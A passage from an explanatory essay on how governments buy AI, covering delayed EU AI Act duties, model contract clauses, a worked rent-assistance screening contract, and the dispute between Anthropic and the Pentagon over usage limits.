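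None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU amendments that took effect on July 27 postponed them, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The rules for the listed high-risk uses, including public benefits, now start on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. In *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, European Parliament Research expects the whole law to be in effect in 2028.

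A public body that doesn't want to wait can use the EU's voluntary model contract clauses. Experts working with the European Commission based them partly on terms that Amsterdam developed, and updated them in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version turns many of the Act's requirements into promises from the supplier to the buyer, and the two sides fill in the intended purpose and accuracy levels themselves.

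The clauses are an attachment to a contract, so they do not cover payment, liability or intellectual property. A council could therefore adopt every clause and still pay its vendor for each refused application.

### Templates for American cities

The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, a questionnaire for vendors, can reveal a poor target variable but can't change it. The coalition's vendor agreement adds contract terms on responsible AI that a city can enforce if a vendor doesn't do what it said in the FactSheet.

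Such terms still seem rare in state contracts. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analyzes thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It classifies 77 percent of their provisions as boilerplate, 5.3 percent as dealing with transparency and 2.4 percent as dealing with fairness and accountability. Because these are shares of provisions rather than contracts, a contract with a hundred provisions could protect people quite well with two good ones. But some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an omission can affect people for that long.

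The federation recommends standard clauses, stricter review for riskier systems, and a rule that vendors must complete a fact sheet to win or renew a contract. That rule would give vendors a stronger reason to fill it out than they have now, since Kuehnert and colleagues found that many leave out performance results.

### Rewriting one purchase

Suppose a county handles 20,000 applications for rent assistance a year. About 2,000 contain a mistake that changes the household's payment by at least $50 a month. The county wants a tool that picks applications for a closer check, and its first draft contract lets the vendor decide most of what the tool optimizes.

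| Part of the deal | First draft | Rewritten contract |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reduce improper payments | Pay every household the right amount |
| Target variable | Vendor decides | A mistake of at least $50 a month in either direction, confirmed by a full review |
| Threshold | Vendor decides | County decides, and the tool may flag at most 5% of correct applications |
| Testing | Vendor's own results | 1,000 random local applications that the vendor hasn't seen |
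| Updates | Vendor decides | New version must pass the same test, or the old one stays |
| Payment | $30 for each flag that leads to a lower payment | Fixed fee, plus $30 for each correct flag, minus $10 for each wrong one |

The new target matters because "improper payments" in the first draft would in practice mean overpayments. A vendor with that contract earns nothing by finding a family that should get $100 more, so it has no reason to design its model to find one.

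The cap has to specify what the 5 percent is a share of, as Amsterdam's experience showed. Here it is 5 percent of the 18,000 correct applications, so the tool may wrongly flag up to 900. If it reaches that limit and also finds 60 percent of the mistakes, or 1,200, staff will check 2,100 applications and find mistakes in 57 percent of them. A contract that said only "5 percent wrong flags" could be read as 5 percent of all flags. With 1,200 correct flags, that would allow only about 63 wrong ones, which few tools could manage.

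Local testing shows whether the tool works on the county's own applicants, but the results are imprecise. About 900 of the 1,000 test applications will be correct. A tool that wrongly flags 5 percent of correct applications in the long run would flag between 32 and 58 of them (3.6 to 6.4 percent) in most tests. For a minority group with 100 correct applications in the sample, the range would be roughly one to nine. To detect unfair treatment of that group, the county would need many more applications from that group. If each full review costs $80, even the basic test costs $80,000.

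The threshold rule determines the payment terms. Suppose the county decides that a correct flag is worth $300 and that a wrong one does $100 of harm, mostly to a family whose rent arrives late. It should check an application when the chance of a mistake is above 100 / (300 + 100) = 25 percent. A vendor that earns $30 for a correct flag and loses $10 for a wrong one also breaks even at 10 / (30 + 10) = 25 percent. The vendor's amounts can be a tenth of the county's because the threshold depends only on their ratio.

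Under the first draft, the vendor loses nothing when it is wrong, so it has a financial incentive to flag any application with the slightest chance of a mistake. If it flagged another 2,000 applications, of which 200 contained overpayments, the first draft would pay it an extra $6,000. Under the new contract, it would gain $6,000 on the correct flags but lose $18,000 on the other 1,800, leaving it $12,000 worse off. It would also have wrongly flagged three times as many applications as the cap allows.

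Even with these payments, the cap is useful because it protects applicants. The $100 is an estimate and may be far too low for a family facing eviction, and the $10 deduction goes to the county, not to the family.

The contract still can't cover everything. People who give up on a confusing form never submit an application, so they affect neither the test nor the fee. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers rewarded for test scores, strong rewards for what the county measures could pull effort away from what it doesn't. With 1,200 correct flags and 900 wrong ones, the accuracy payment comes to $27,000. That is enough, alongside a fixed fee of perhaps $150,000, to discourage careless flagging without making the flags the vendor's only concern.

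Someone at the county also had to choose the $300 and $100 figures, and Mulligan and Bamberger would want that decision made in public. The first draft also set a ratio by putting the cost of a wrong flag at zero, but no council member would have had to vote for it.

### Leverage, expertise and cost

A vendor with plenty of customers could refuse the county's terms, and even the federal government has had trouble imposing its own. GSA received more than 75 comments on its AI clause last summer. Palantir wanted the agency to withdraw the clause, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) also describes objections from Microsoft and Nvidia. Several of the changes made after the March draft suited the companies, though some also fixed real defects, such as that draft's failure to define "AI capabilities".

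Buyers' lack of expertise is harder to fix with a template. OMB tells federal agencies to bring together specialists in purchasing, privacy, civil rights and technology, but a small county may have one person covering all four. The Federation of American Scientists found that federal staff also struggle to navigate the layers of AI guidance and older purchasing rules, particularly when deciding at what stage to assess risks.

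Complying with the rules also costs money, and the cost doesn't shrink much with the size of the contract. If testing and paperwork cost a vendor $150,000, that is 1.5 percent of a $10 million contract but 15 percent of a $1 million one. The median in a 2023 collection of more than 600 state AI contracts was about $1 million. A large company can reuse the documents for its next customer, while a start-up may not have another customer and may depend on a bigger developer for much of the required information. PSC (2026), a trade group for government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the requirements and reduce the compliance burden.

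Stricter review for riskier systems answers part of this objection. An $80,000 test is justified for the county's screening tool but not for a program that formats letters. Cities could also share the cost of testing, though each would still need to test some local cases. But rules that apply only to formal purchases won't cover the free tools and small card purchases through which cities get much of their AI.

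### Little evidence of changed systems

Researchers have written many guidelines and templates for buying AI but, as Johnson and colleagues note, have done very little work on whether these help. The newest rules are too recent to have produced results, since GSA's clause is less than two months old and Europe's main duties haven't taken effect.

Agencies' documented compliance with the older federal requirements is mixed at best. Brookings found that most entries for deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required risk information. Agencies may have done work that they didn't report, and they compiled the inventory before the April 2026 deadline for meeting M-25-21's minimum practices. Still, an agency that can't describe its tests on a form is unlikely to have used them to change a model.

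OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in their models in the fall of 2025, a few months after Trump's order. They may have done so because a very large customer had announced what it would buy. But both companies had worked on political bias before the order, and they had other reasons to care about it, such as having users of every political opinion.

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania is a more direct example of a public body changing a target. It commissioned a model for its child-abuse hotline from university researchers and owns the result. The first version predicted whether someone would call about the child again and whether the child would be removed from home. The county later dropped the prediction of repeat calls, which depend heavily on who chooses to call. No special AI purchasing rule required this change. The county could make it because it controlled the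 model, and most buyers of commercial software don't have the right to make such changes.

### When the seller wants the limits

In most of these cases, a public buyer tries to restrain its vendor, but in this dispute Anthropic tried to restrain the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for all lawful purposes. When they couldn't agree, the government told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might endanger national security.

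The government argues that elected officials and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. It says that a general can't run an operation while wondering whether a supplier will object, and that voters can't remove a company's chief executive. Anthropic has argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for weapons that choose their own targets, and that surveillance law doesn't yet account for what AI can do with scattered personal data. It also argues that the government may buy from another supplier but may not punish a company for its views.

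The courts have split. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

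The argument soon spread beyond the military. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places GSA's March draft directly after the government's break with Anthropic. The draft would have licensed AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". Under it, a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies, though vendors wouldn't have had to retrain their models. In June GSA narrowed the license to the purposes in each contract.

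In Hart and colleagues' terms, the two sides were fighting over who decides when neither the contract nor the law settles a question. Contract language allowing "all lawful purposes" lets the buyer decide in every such case, which is reassuring only if the law already forbids the uses people fear. The seller can write limits that cover some of these cases, but then a private company chooses which ones and may change its mind. Mountain View's police had the opposite problem with their license-plate cameras, because they wanted narrower use than the vendor's settings allowed. In both disputes, the vendor could still influence the product after selling it, and the people under surveillance had no part in the contract.
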